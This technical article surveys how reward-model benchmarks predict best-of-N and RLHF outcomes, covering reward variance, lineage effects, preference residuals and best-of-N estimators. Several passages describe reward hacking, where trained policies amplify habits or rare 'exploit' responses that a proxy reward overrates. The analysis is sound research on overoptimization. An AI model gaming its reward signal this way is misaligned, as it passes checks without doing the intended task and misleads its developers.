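Suppose 5% of a policy's responses have an irrelevant habit, such as a certain kind of opening sentence, and a reward model adds 0.3 to their scores. The rest of the score doesn't depend on the habit and has a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-16 selection raises the share of selected responses with the habit from 5% to about 8%, which would barely affect the results. If the policy is instead trained to maximize the reward minus a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β), apart from a normalizing constant. At β = 0.05, the odds of the habit rise by a factor of e^6, or about 400, and its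 share rises from 5% to 95%. Real training usually stops before it reaches that optimum, but it moves in that direction.

This explains how a small fault can stay hidden, but not why reward models from another lineage would have more such faults. Malik and colleagues found a clue in a separate test, where reward models ranked responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. A preference for Llama's way of writing has little effect when all 16 candidates come from Tulu. But during PPO, the policy could drift towards whatever features that preference rewards. Malik and colleagues did not test this explanation.

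Another possible explanation is that the reward models differ in the scale of their scores. Doubling every score doesn't change which answer is selected, but unless the training code rescales the rewards, it changes the optimal policy in the same way as halving the KL penalty. The spread of a reward model's scores also affects how fast a policy learns. Trying one other KL penalty makes it less likely that scale is the whole explanation, but doesn't rule it out.

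Results from other groups suggest that the lineage effect is not universal. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports RLHF results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with reward models from several families. On AlpacaEval, the policy scored 23.7 before training and 50.0 after training with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which is built from Llama. It scored 48.6 and 51.7 with two InternLM2 reward models, and 50.6 with a Skywork reward model built from Google's Gemma. On Arena-Hard, the smaller InternLM2 reward model raised the policy's score from 42.3 to 45.3, while the one built from Llama lowered it to 39.8. These reward models also differ in size and training data, which could hide a small advantage from shared lineage. But an effect as large as the one in the Tulu experiment, which removed most of the benefit of training, should have been visible.

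### Different data, and the advice to copy the recipe

The two reward models trained only on the Skywork mix also led to weaker policies, although they were built from Tulu. Malik and colleagues attribute this to prompts, because PPO used prompts from the Tulu mix that were not in these reward models' training data. But the Tulu mix also has more than three times as many pairs, and it includes responses written by Tulu 3 8B SFT itself, so a reward model trained on it has learned from the kind of text that the policy produces. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters.

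This mismatch was also visible in best-of-16 selection, where the two reward models averaged 49.2 and 50.0, below all but one of the nine trained on the Tulu mix. A developer could therefore have detected the data problem, but not the lineage problem, with a best-of-N test on the policy's own responses.

Shang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a reward model's value to depend on the policy it trains. For a simplified softmax policy, they compare training on the true reward with training on a proxy that is wrong only about certain responses. If the policy produces those responses rarely enough at the start, the two trained policies stay close together for a given length of training. The same errors could therefore be harmless for one policy and serious for another that produces such responses often. A benchmark that uses a fixed set of responses from twenty language models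 gives each reward model one score, regardless of which policy it will train.

Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to reuse the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than its finished weights. For best-of-N, a developer can reasonably pick a ready-made reward model by its benchmark score. For PPO, they should train a new one from their own model, using the data and settings that worked well elsewhere. In the Tulu experiment, applying the recipe with both preference mixes to Tulu instead of Llama Instruct lowered the benchmark score by about four points but raised the score after PPO by about five.

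Following that advice requires a separate reward model for each new policy family and access to the training data, which isn't always public. Other evidence for a lineage effect is weaker, so a developer who already has a good ready-made reward model could first run a short PPO trial and retrain the reward model only if the policy fails to improve.

### How many reward models are behind each correlation

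Many benchmark papers now report how well benchmark scores correlate with results from selecting answers or training, but few test many reward models. The intervals below are approximate and treat the reward models as independent.

| Benchmark and outcome | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| RewardBench 2, PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.89 |
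| RM-Bench, PPO | 4 | 0.55 | −0.87 to 0.99 |
| R-Align, accuracy on HelpSteer3, PPO | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| R-Align, fidelity on HelpSteer3, PPO | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Personalized RewardBench, best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 (Spearman) | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Personalized RewardBench, PPO | 6 | 0.37 (Spearman) | −0.63 to 0.91 |

Even the first interval is probably too narrow, because many of the 113 reward models are variants that Malik and colleagues trained from a few base models and two datasets. The 0.72 figure comes from their published scores, including those of the three deliberately weak reward models.

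*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to predict PPO results. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect responses for most of the benchmark, so a reward model could not pick the correct one simply by recognizing the stronger writer. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version with the same mistake got 4.66. To check the benchmark, Liu and colleagues took four reward models from an earlier Tulu release, each trained on a different dataset, and the four policies trained on them with PPO. The reward models' RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' performance, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench.

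The reported p-value of 0.07 fits a calculation with 12 data points, presumably the four reward models in each of three areas (mathematics, code and safety). But results for the same reward model in different areas are not independent. With four independent points, a correlation of 0.55 has a p-value of 0.45. RM-Bench may well be the better predictor, but a test with so few reward models was unlikely to show it.

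*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), another early benchmark, checked its results only against selection. It has more than 18,000 pairs of responses from 49 kinds of situation, with GPT-4 as the gold model that judged which response was better. In a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 75% of the helpfulness comparisons and 78% of the harmlessness ones. RMB also has best-of-N items, where a reward model must score one good response above at least two worse ones. Results on these items correlated more strongly with real best-of-N performance on outside tests than results on pairs did, and RMB as a whole correlated more strongly with that performance than the original RewardBench did.

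Items with several wrong responses can separate reward models that score similarly on pairs. On RMB's harmlessness pairs, Starling-RM-34B ordered 79.5% correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.4%. On the harmlessness best-of-N items, Starling-RM-34B got 67.4% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 51.8%. RewardBench 2 also uses several wrong responses, with four responses per prompt in total.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

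The second score in *R-Align*, called fidelity, counts a verdict only if it is correct and the stated reason is sound. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair, then judged whether the reward model had identified the same decisive difference. In the paper's example, a user says a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but gives the reply's bullet points as the reason, so the verdict counts towards accuracy but not fidelity.

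As on HelpSteer3, fidelity correlated much more strongly than accuracy with the quality of the trained policies on pairs from RewardBench 2 (0.924 versus 0.382) and PPE (0.963 versus 0.220). Much of this contrast comes from one of the seven reward models, RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed. Its accuracy was close to the others', but 59% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had unsound reasons. Without it, the correlations for accuracy rise to 0.81 on HelpSteer3, 0.66 on RewardBench 2 and 0.65 on PPE, while those for fidelity become 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92.

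Fidelity is still the better predictor on all three, but the difference is much smaller and is based on six reward models, all versions of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. The policy was Qwen3-8B. RRM-32B was the only reward model not built from Qwen3, so a lineage effect could also have contributed to the collapse. The reference explanations also depend on Gemini 3 Pro. People checked 53 of its judgments about another model's reasoning and largely agreed with them (F1 of 0.90), but the sample is small.

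### Six reward models and a collapsed policy

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. In each pair, both responses are of good general quality, but only one meets the needs the user had described. Across six reward models, accuracy on these pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.257 with the results of best-of-16 selection and 0.371 with the results of PPO. The correlations were lower, from 0.029 to 0.143, for two earlier sets of personalized comparisons.

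With six reward models, two unrelated rankings have a correlation of at least 0.257 about 33% of the time and at least 0.371 about 25% of the time. The correlation would have to reach 0.886 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The paper defends its rankings with narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, based on 767 to 1,074 pairs per domain. Those intervals show that the accuracy of these six reward models was measured precisely, but not that the benchmark would rank a seventh correctly.

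The reward model with the lowest accuracy, InternLM2's 1.8-billion-parameter model, came second in both best-of-16 and PPO. The best-of-16 and PPO rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94, whereas selection and training results had diverged in the Tulu experiment. One reason may be that the policy was a small Qwen model and none of the six reward models came from Qwen. If all six are mismatched with the policy, the mismatch may not change their order.

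Two tests can rank reward models similarly and still produce very different scores. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model came last in both tests. In best-of-16, it still improved on the untrained policy in all three subject areas, raising the arts and entertainment score from 0.123 to 0.150. After PPO without a KL penalty, the policy trained with it scored 0.007 in that area.

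## Reward models that rank perfectly but train poorly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still work poorly for training. Rank correlation and pairwise accuracy are the same whether a good response beats a bad one by 1,000 points or by 0.001. The size of that gap doesn't affect best-of-N either, but it can strongly affect training.

### The same order with different gaps

Best-of-N selects the same response after any change to the scores that preserves their order, such as doubling or cubing them. But these changes can alter the result of training with a KL penalty. The optimal policy for that training is proportional to the initial policy times e^(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, so it depends on the differences between scores.

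Suppose a policy gives a good response and a bad one equally often. Best-of-2 returns the bad response only if both samples are bad, which happens a quarter of the time.

| Score gap | Probability of the good response after optimal training | Probability under best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

All three reward models have a pairwise accuracy of 100%. But for the one with the smallest reward gap, the KL penalty outweighs almost any reward the policy could gain by changing.

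Without a KL penalty, the policy would eventually produce the good response every time in all three cases, but a smaller gap would slow training. In this example, if the policy has one adjustable number per response and follows the exact gradient, a gap ten times smaller makes training take ten times as long.

### Reward variance and slow training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this slowdown in general in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They use reward variance to measure how well a reward model separates a policy's responses. For one prompt, this is the average squared difference between a response's score and the policy's mean score. Equivalently, it is half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. In the example above, the variance is 0.25 for a gap of 1 and 0.0025 for a gap of 0.1.

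Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may score excellent responses far above terrible ones, but if the policy produces neither, the variance is low.

Their main theorem gives a minimum training time. Let V be the reward variance of the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time until the policy's average score on a prompt rises by a chosen amount is at least

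C / V^(1/3)

The result holds for any score, including the gold score. C depends on the chosen amount, the KL weight, the maximum response length and how much the network's outputs change when its weights change. If V is 1,000 times smaller and C stays the same, the minimum time is ten times longer. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps.

The proof starts from the gradient. In a simple policy with one adjustable number (a logit) for each response, and leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient for a response's logit is

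probability of the response × (its score − the average score)

If all the likely responses score close to the average, the second factor is small for each of them. An unlikely response may score far above the average, but its first factor is small. Low reward variance therefore means a small gradient.

Razin and colleagues show that when the reward variance is low, the initial gradient is small and can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives are also small. The weights therefore stay near their initial values for a long time, during which the policy and its average score under any reward function hardly change.

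### Accurate but slow, inaccurate but fast

A perfectly accurate reward model can still have arbitrarily low reward variance. Razin and colleagues prove that for any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. Their proof assumes a policy with one logit per response.

The inaccurate reward model gives one very good response a score of 1. It scores all the others near zero and ranks them in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, it orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Training still works if the initial policy produces the very good response often enough, because training moves probability towards the one response with a high score.

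The same reward model would be terrible for best-of-N. If the policy produces the very good response 1% of the time, that response appears among 16 samples only 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, the reward model selects the worst response available. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however small the gaps between its rewards.

These proofs show that an accurate reward model can make training slow, not that it usually does. At almost any level of accuracy, training can be fast or slow depending on the reward model.

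A similar construction shows why the best reward model can differ between policies. Suppose A and B are both excellent responses. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, and another does the same for B. If a policy produces A 20% of the time and B once in 10,000 samples, the reward variance is 0.64 under the reward model that favours A and 0.0004 under the one that favours B. Training is fast with the first reward model and extremely slow with the second. A policy that often produces B and hardly ever A would instead train faster with the second.

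### A gold model that trained more slowly than its proxies

Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold model and took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The policy was Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, which they first fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm. They trained five proxies on ArmoRM's labels. The proxies differed in the share of prompts whose labelled responses came from the policy. Responses to the remaining prompts came from UltraFeedback.

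They made a sixth reward model from ArmoRM by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This preserves the order of responses to every prompt but removes nearly all the training signal from that half. They then trained the policy with RLOO three times on each reward model, with a KL weight of 0.05.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Rank by gold gain after one epoch |
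|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

Razin and colleagues plot the gold gains but don't list them, so the last column gives the only order that fits their published rank correlations. An epoch here covers half of the training prompts.

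The shrunken ArmoRM made no mistakes in ordering the policy's responses, yet four proxies that misordered more than a third of them produced larger gold gains. The shrunken ArmoRM did beat the proxy with the lowest accuracy on those responses, even though that proxy had almost three times as much variance.

Among the five learned proxies, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses fall together, so comparing these proxies can't show which property matters. The evidence that separates the two comes from the shrunken ArmoRM, an artificial case. Developers are unlikely to meet a reward model that ranks responses perfectly on every prompt but gives them nearly equal rewards on half of the prompts.

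Training on the original ArmoRM is a more natural comparison. As the gold reward model, ArmoRM is perfectly accurate by definition, and its reward variance was 0.256. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies raised the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training on the proxies, the ArmoRM score levelled off sooner than it did when training on ArmoRM, and sometimes fell.

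Part of ArmoRM's slow start may come from how the researchers put the reward models on a common scale. They divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over all sampled responses to all prompts. On that scale, a variance of 0.256 means only about a quarter of the variation in ArmoRM's scores is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts and doesn't help training, because RLOO compares responses to the same prompt. Dividing by the overall standard deviation therefore shrank ArmoRM's score differences within each prompt more than it shrank those of the proxies.

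### How well variance predicts the gold gain

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, with different initial fine-tuning, and with another gold model, a 2-billion-parameter reward model built from Gemma. Each row below gives Pearson correlations across six reward models after one epoch. The combined measure averages variance and accuracy.

| Policy and gold model | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and gold gain | Combined measure and gold gain |
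|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, ArmoRM | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B, ArmoRM | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, ArmoRM | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia 1B, Gemma reward model | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Reward variance predicts the proxy gain well, but some of that correlation arises because the gain is measured in the reward model's own scores. If two policies move equally far from their starting point, the one whose reward model spreads its scores more widely will usually have the larger gain.

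Developers care about the gold gain, and variance alone predicts it much less reliably. With six reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and only the first of the four correlations between variance and gold gain does. The combined measure did at least as well as variance alone in every setting, which makes sense because a policy needs a signal that is both strong and correct.

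*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), a later paper on DPO, says this work established that reward variance matters more than accuracy, a stronger claim than the experiments with public reward models support. Razin and colleagues trained six policies of about 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of four reward models. The least accurate, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance with every policy and always produced the largest proxy gain. But its gold gain was the lowest of the four for four policies and the second-lowest for the other two.

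In the same experiments, the best reward model depended on the policy. Here are results for two of the four reward models with three of the policies. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had a RewardBench score of 90.9, and RM-Tulu-V2-8B had 74.5.

| Policy | Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | GRM-Llama | 0.562 | 73.7% | 0.278 |
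| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | RM-Tulu | 0.600 | 73.7% | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | GRM-Llama | 0.323 | 75.8% | 0.124 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | RM-Tulu | 0.299 | 75.1% | 0.097 |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | GRM-Llama | 0.518 | 73.5% | 0.167 |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | RM-Tulu | 0.527 | 74.1% | 0.131 |

For the two Llama policies, accuracy is nearly equal and the reward model with the higher variance trains the better policy, as the theory predicts. For Pythia, RM-Tulu has slightly higher accuracy and variance but trains a clearly worse policy, so something else must also matter. RM-Tulu's advantage on the fine-tuned Llama policy also disappeared when the researchers replaced RLOO with GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm.

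GRM-Llama, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score, was the best choice for four of the six policies, including all three of the larger ones, so choosing a reward model by its benchmark score would have worked reasonably well. Low variance could also have contributed to the plateau in PPO results in the RewardBench 2 experiments, but Malik and colleagues did not report the variance.

### The preference residual

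*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, which researchers at Apple first posted in May 2026, approaches the problem through the distance between proxy and gold scores. It defines the preference residual of a response as

n = proxy score − gold score

and derives exactly how much gold reward a developer loses by training on the proxy instead of the gold model. The derivation assumes that both policies reach the optimum for the same β. The proxy-trained policy is then the gold-trained policy with each response's probability multiplied by e^(n/β) and rescaled to sum to 1. The loss in average gold score can be written as

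loss = −Cov(gold score, e^(n/β)) / E(e^(n/β))

where the covariance and the average E are over the gold-trained policy's responses. The loss is large when the proxy underrates good responses relative to bad ones. Dividing by β inside the exponential means that a weaker KL penalty magnifies the effect of any residual.

In the two-response example, suppose the gold scores are 1 and 0 and the proxy scores are 0.1 and 0, so the residuals (proxy minus gold) are −0.9 and 0. The proxy ranks the responses perfectly, but training on it gives an average gold score of 0.73, which is 0.27 lower than the 0.99995 from training on the gold model.

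A large residual doesn't always cause a loss. If the proxy adds 10 to every score on a prompt, n is 10 everywhere, the covariance is zero and the trained policy is the same. If the proxy scores are 10 and 0, the residual on the good response is 9, but the policy chooses that response even more reliably. The effect on training depends on how the residual varies between good and bad responses, so its average size can be misleading.

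The paper also proves that a small residual guarantees a small loss when all scores are bounded. The loss is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the gold score times the root-mean-square residual. For scores between −1 and 1, the constant can be as large as e^(2/β)/β, which is about 7 at β = 1 but about 5 billion at β = 0.1. The loss can never exceed 2 on that scale, so with a weak KL penalty the guarantee is of little use unless the residual is tiny.

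Training in practice also falls well short of the assumed optimum. In the paper's experiment on safe responses, the theoretical maximum gain in reward was 2.76, but the best PPO run gained 2.08 and the best DPO run 1.69. The paper has no experiment that measures the loss from using a proxy.

### What comparisons reveal about distance

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* attributes large residuals to training on comparisons, which it says capture only the relative order of responses. That description is accurate for labels without noise, such as those in the 2022 OpenAI experiment.

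Comparisons from human labellers do contain information about distance, because a larger majority for one response corresponds to a larger Bradley-Terry gap. Training can recover these gaps if there are enough labels and the pairs overlap enough. But the gaps measure how widely people agree, which can differ from how much better a response is. If 95% of people prefer the version of a medical answer without a typo, but only 60% prefer the version of another answer without a dangerous error because many don't notice it, the typo gets a gap of 2.9 and the error a gap of 0.4.

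The paper's example depends on missing comparisons. Suppose labellers compare step-by-step answers only with each other, and short answers only with each other. Adding 0.5 to the reward of every step-by-step answer and subtracting 0.5 from that of every short one leaves the training loss unchanged. At β = 0.1, this shift multiplies the odds of a step-by-step answer by about 22,000. It can also reverse the ranking of a short answer and a step-by-step one, so it would harm best-of-N as well.

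The paper concludes that developers should collect labels on how much better a response is. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes something similar, adding two coarse anchor labels to the usual comparisons. Its reward model estimates a mean and a variance for each response's score, and comparisons alone don't determine both. The anchors made the model more resistant to reward hacking under PPO, and still helped with half the anchor data. The variance it estimates for each response is different from the reward variance that affects training speed.

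### What rescaling can and can't repair

If a reward model's gaps are all too small by the same factor, a developer can restore the optimal policy exactly by multiplying the scores by that factor or dividing the KL weight β by it. In the two-response example, a gap of 0.1 with β = 0.01 gives the good response a probability of 0.99995, the same as a gap of 1 with β = 0.1.

Rescaling did not help when Razin and colleagues tried it. Their preliminary tests with larger scores showed the same trends, as did runs with other KL weights. They point out that training estimates the gradient from a few samples, two per prompt in their case. When the variance is low, noise can dominate that estimate, and larger scores amplify the noise along with the signal. They also used Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so larger scores barely change the step size.

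A single factor also can't correct gaps that are too small on only some prompts. With the shrunken ArmoRM, a gap of 1 becomes 0.001 on half of the prompts. At β = 0.1, optimal training would raise the good response's probability on those prompts from 0.5 to only 0.5025. Reaching 0.73 would require β = 0.001, which would practically remove the KL penalty on the other prompts.

A developer who reduces β to strengthen a weak but correct preference also strengthens every error the reward model makes. Suppose that one response in a million is an exploit, and the proxy scores it 1 point above all the others. The optimal policy produces the exploit about 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost all the time at β = 0.01.

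Scaling the scores separately for each prompt would fix the shrunken ArmoRM, and standard GRPO does this by dividing by the spread of the sampled scores. But when all the responses to a prompt are equally good, this division magnifies meaningless differences between their scores. Rescaling by a positive factor also can't correct a wrong ranking.

### A test that uses the size of the gaps

A developer with a gold model can account for score gaps without training a policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* suggests sampling responses from the initial policy and scoring them with the proxy and gold models. The developer then averages the gold scores with weights proportional to e^(proxy score/β) and subtracts their ordinary average. The difference estimates how much optimal training on the proxy would raise the average gold score.

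Suppose four sampled responses have gold scores of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and β is 0.1. A proxy that scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an estimated gain of 0.48. Another proxy that scores them 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 has an estimated gain of 0.04. Both have a tau of 1 and select the same response in best-of-4.

Real estimates need far more than four responses. In the paper's experiments, about 1,000 per prompt were usually enough, but a smaller β requires more because a few high-scoring responses dominate the average. The estimate also misses any exploit that doesn't appear in the sample. It predicts the optimal policy, which PPO may not get close to.

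## Choosing N, and what a best-of-N score can hide

A best-of-N score depends on the reward model, the policy that supplies the responses, and N. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two reward models to select answers from three language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. At N = 256, Skywork-Reward-V2 raised accuracy by 23.7 percentage points with Gemma 2 2B but by only 3.1 points with Qwen3.5 4B. The weaker OASST-RM-2.1 raised accuracy by 4.2 points with Gemma and lowered it by 1.5 points with Qwen. A developer who tested OASST-RM-2.1 only on Gemma's answers would have expected it to help Qwen too.

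### The random pick and the best available pick

If all N answers to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, the choice of reward model makes no difference. When a policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the chance of getting all right or all wrong answers is pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.9, that is 66% at N = 4 and 19% at N = 16.

This is one reason Frick and colleagues dropped very easy and very hard prompts from their benchmark. Another is that when only one response is correct, it may be a lucky guess at a multiple-choice letter, supported by nonsensical reasoning, and a reward model that rightly gives it a low score would be penalized. Dropping these prompts makes the test more sensitive, but its scores then no longer measure how much users would gain on ordinary requests.

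Suppose a reward model chooses among four answers to each of ten prompts. Policy A gets all four right on six prompts, all four wrong on one, and two right on each of the other three. Policy B gets exactly one right on every prompt.

| Policy | Random pick | Reward model's pick | Best available pick | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 80% | 90% | 33% |
| B | 25% | 60% | 100% | 47% |

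The raw score is higher with policy A, but the reward model selects better with policy B. The last column is the NDR for best-of-N, since the gold reward itself would make the best available pick. That column shouldn't replace the others, because a third of the possible gain is only five percentage points with policy A.

### One pool of responses for every N

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, a paper on an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, gave the general formula for the pool method that the 2022 OpenAI experiment used. Draw M responses, where M is at least N, and sort them by proxy score from lowest to highest. Then multiply the gold score of the i-th lowest response by

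C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

and add up the results. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a.

The denominator counts the subsets of N responses. The numerator counts those in which response i has the highest proxy score, because the other N − 1 responses must all come from the i − 1 below it. For M = 4 and N = 2, the formula gives the same weights as before: 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The estimate is unbiased because any N of the M independent samples have the same distribution as N fresh ones, and averaging over subsets doesn't change the expected value.

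Suppose four responses, ordered from lowest to highest proxy score, have gold scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. At N = 2, the estimated gold score of the proxy's pick is 0.5/6 + 0.9/3 + 0.4/2 = 0.58. Sorting the responses by gold score instead and applying the same weights gives the highest estimate possible with these responses.

| N | Random pick | Proxy's pick | Best available pick | Share of possible gain |
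|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | −25% |

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* applies this estimator with a gold reward model. Nakano and colleagues had earlier used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of their data, to score the answers that the first one picked. The second model's scores predicted human preference well up to N = 64. They expected its scores to be too high at much larger N, because strong enough selection on the first model would pick answers that the second one overrates too.

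When proxy scores are tied, *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) averages the weights within each tied group, because otherwise the result would depend on the order of the responses in the file.

Shah and Li mainly study judges that give the same response different marks on different occasions. If such a judge serves as gold, the best available pick looks better than it is. For example, if 16 responses are equally good and each mark has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest mark will be about 1.8 points too high on average. Even a perfect reward model would then seem to miss a gain that doesn't exist. To correct for this, they collect several marks per response, select with all but one of them and evaluate with the one left out. They repeat this for each mark and average the results.

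### When N approaches the size of the pool

The response with the highest proxy score has a weight of N/M. At N = M it has all the weight, so the estimate for that prompt is a single gold score. When N is large, the estimate has roughly the same variance as an average of about 2M/N − 1 equally weighted responses. For a pool of 512 responses, that is about 15 responses at N = 64 and 3 at N = 256.

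Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. The curve looks smooth even where it is inaccurate, because estimates for neighbouring values of N use nearly the same top responses and so have nearly the same errors.

There is no estimate for N above M, and extrapolating is risky because a small pool can miss a rare exploit. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two reward models' picks differ in quality only within the top share δ of the ranking, their best-of-N results can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ of the gold score's range. If δ is 0.1%, this limit is 3% of the range at N = 32 and 63% at N = 1,000.

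Gui and colleagues also tried using the top of the ranking to choose N. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, for 65 combinations, using the 32-response pools from Frick and colleagues. In six combinations, all on programming problems, the reward model's top four responses were worse on average than the whole pool. One of the six involved Eurus-RM-7B, which Ichihara and colleagues used as their gold model. In that combination, best-of-N accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at N = 32.

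In those six cases, using half the prompts to choose a limit on N raised accuracy on the other half by an average of 9.2 points over N = 32. But ordinary rank accuracy, which uses the whole ranking, predicted where a limit would help almost as well as the quality of the top four did. On these data, rank accuracy was enough to identify the reward models that needed a limit, but not to determine which N was safe.

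### Estimating the result from one rating per prompt

The pool estimator needs a gold score for every response. These scores are cheap to get from a gold model but expensive to get from people. Schweisthal and colleagues consider a developer who has only one rated response per prompt, for instance from user feedback. The developer can draw more responses from the same language model but can't have them rated. Their estimator for this case works in four steps.

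1. Draw M more responses to each prompt and score all M + 1 with the proxy.

2. Use a separate model to predict the reward of each response, and apply the pool weights to these predictions. This gives a predicted best-of-N reward for the prompt, which may be wrong because the predictions may be wrong.

3. Estimate how many times more likely best-of-N is to return the rated response than the policy is to write it. If a share F of the policy's responses score lower and there are no ties, this factor is N × Fᴺ⁻¹. The pool gives an unbiased estimate of it, N × C(L, N − 1)/C(M, N − 1), where L is how many of the M new responses score lower.

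4. Subtract the rated response's predicted reward from its actual reward, multiply the difference by the factor and add it to the prediction from step 2. Average the totals over all prompts.

For example, at N = 2, a rated response that scores above 80% of the others has a factor of 1.6. If its predicted reward was 0.7 and its actual reward was 1, the correction is 1.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.48.

Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust, because it is accurate if either the predictions or the factors are accurate. Here the factors are unbiased by construction, so poor predictions add noise but no bias. The method also doesn't need the language model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't reveal.

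The correction again works poorly when N is large. At N = 256, a rated response at the 90th percentile has a factor of practically zero, so only the few rated responses near the top contribute to the correction. In the GSM8K experiment, 3,973 rated prompts were equivalent to about 25 equally weighted ones at N = 256.

Schweisthal and colleagues propose two rules for choosing N. Value Maximization picks the N with the highest estimated reward. Safe Improvement estimates the gain over N = 1 and computes simultaneous lower confidence bounds for every N, to account for the search over several values. It picks the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero.

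They tested both rules with powers of two up to 256 as the candidate values of N. In each of 100 runs, they revealed whether one answer per prompt was correct, used this to choose N, and measured the gain on 1,319 separate test problems. The table gives average gains over N = 1 in percentage points, with the share of runs that lowered accuracy in brackets.

| Reward model and policy | Always N = 256 | Value Maximization | Safe Improvement |
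|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma 2 2B | 23.7 (0%) | 22.9 (0%) | 20.6 (0%) |
| Skywork, Llama 3.2 3B | 15.9 (0%) | 15.1 (0%) | 14.1 (0%) |
| Skywork, Qwen3.5 4B | 3.1 (0%) | 2.9 (0%) | 2.2 (0%) |
| OASST, Gemma 2 2B | 4.2 (0%) | 4.5 (0%) | 4.0 (0%) |
| OASST, Llama 3.2 3B | −0.5 (100%) | −0.1 (53%) | −0.1 (12%) |
| OASST, Qwen3.5 4B | −1.5 (100%) | −0.8 (73%) | −0.2 (14%) |

With the good reward model, caution only reduced accuracy. With OASST-RM-2.1 and Qwen, N = 1 was best, and Safe Improvement made harmful choices of N much rarer. It still made them in 14% of runs, although in theory the rate should be at most about 5% with enough data. At N = 256, the estimator's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time.

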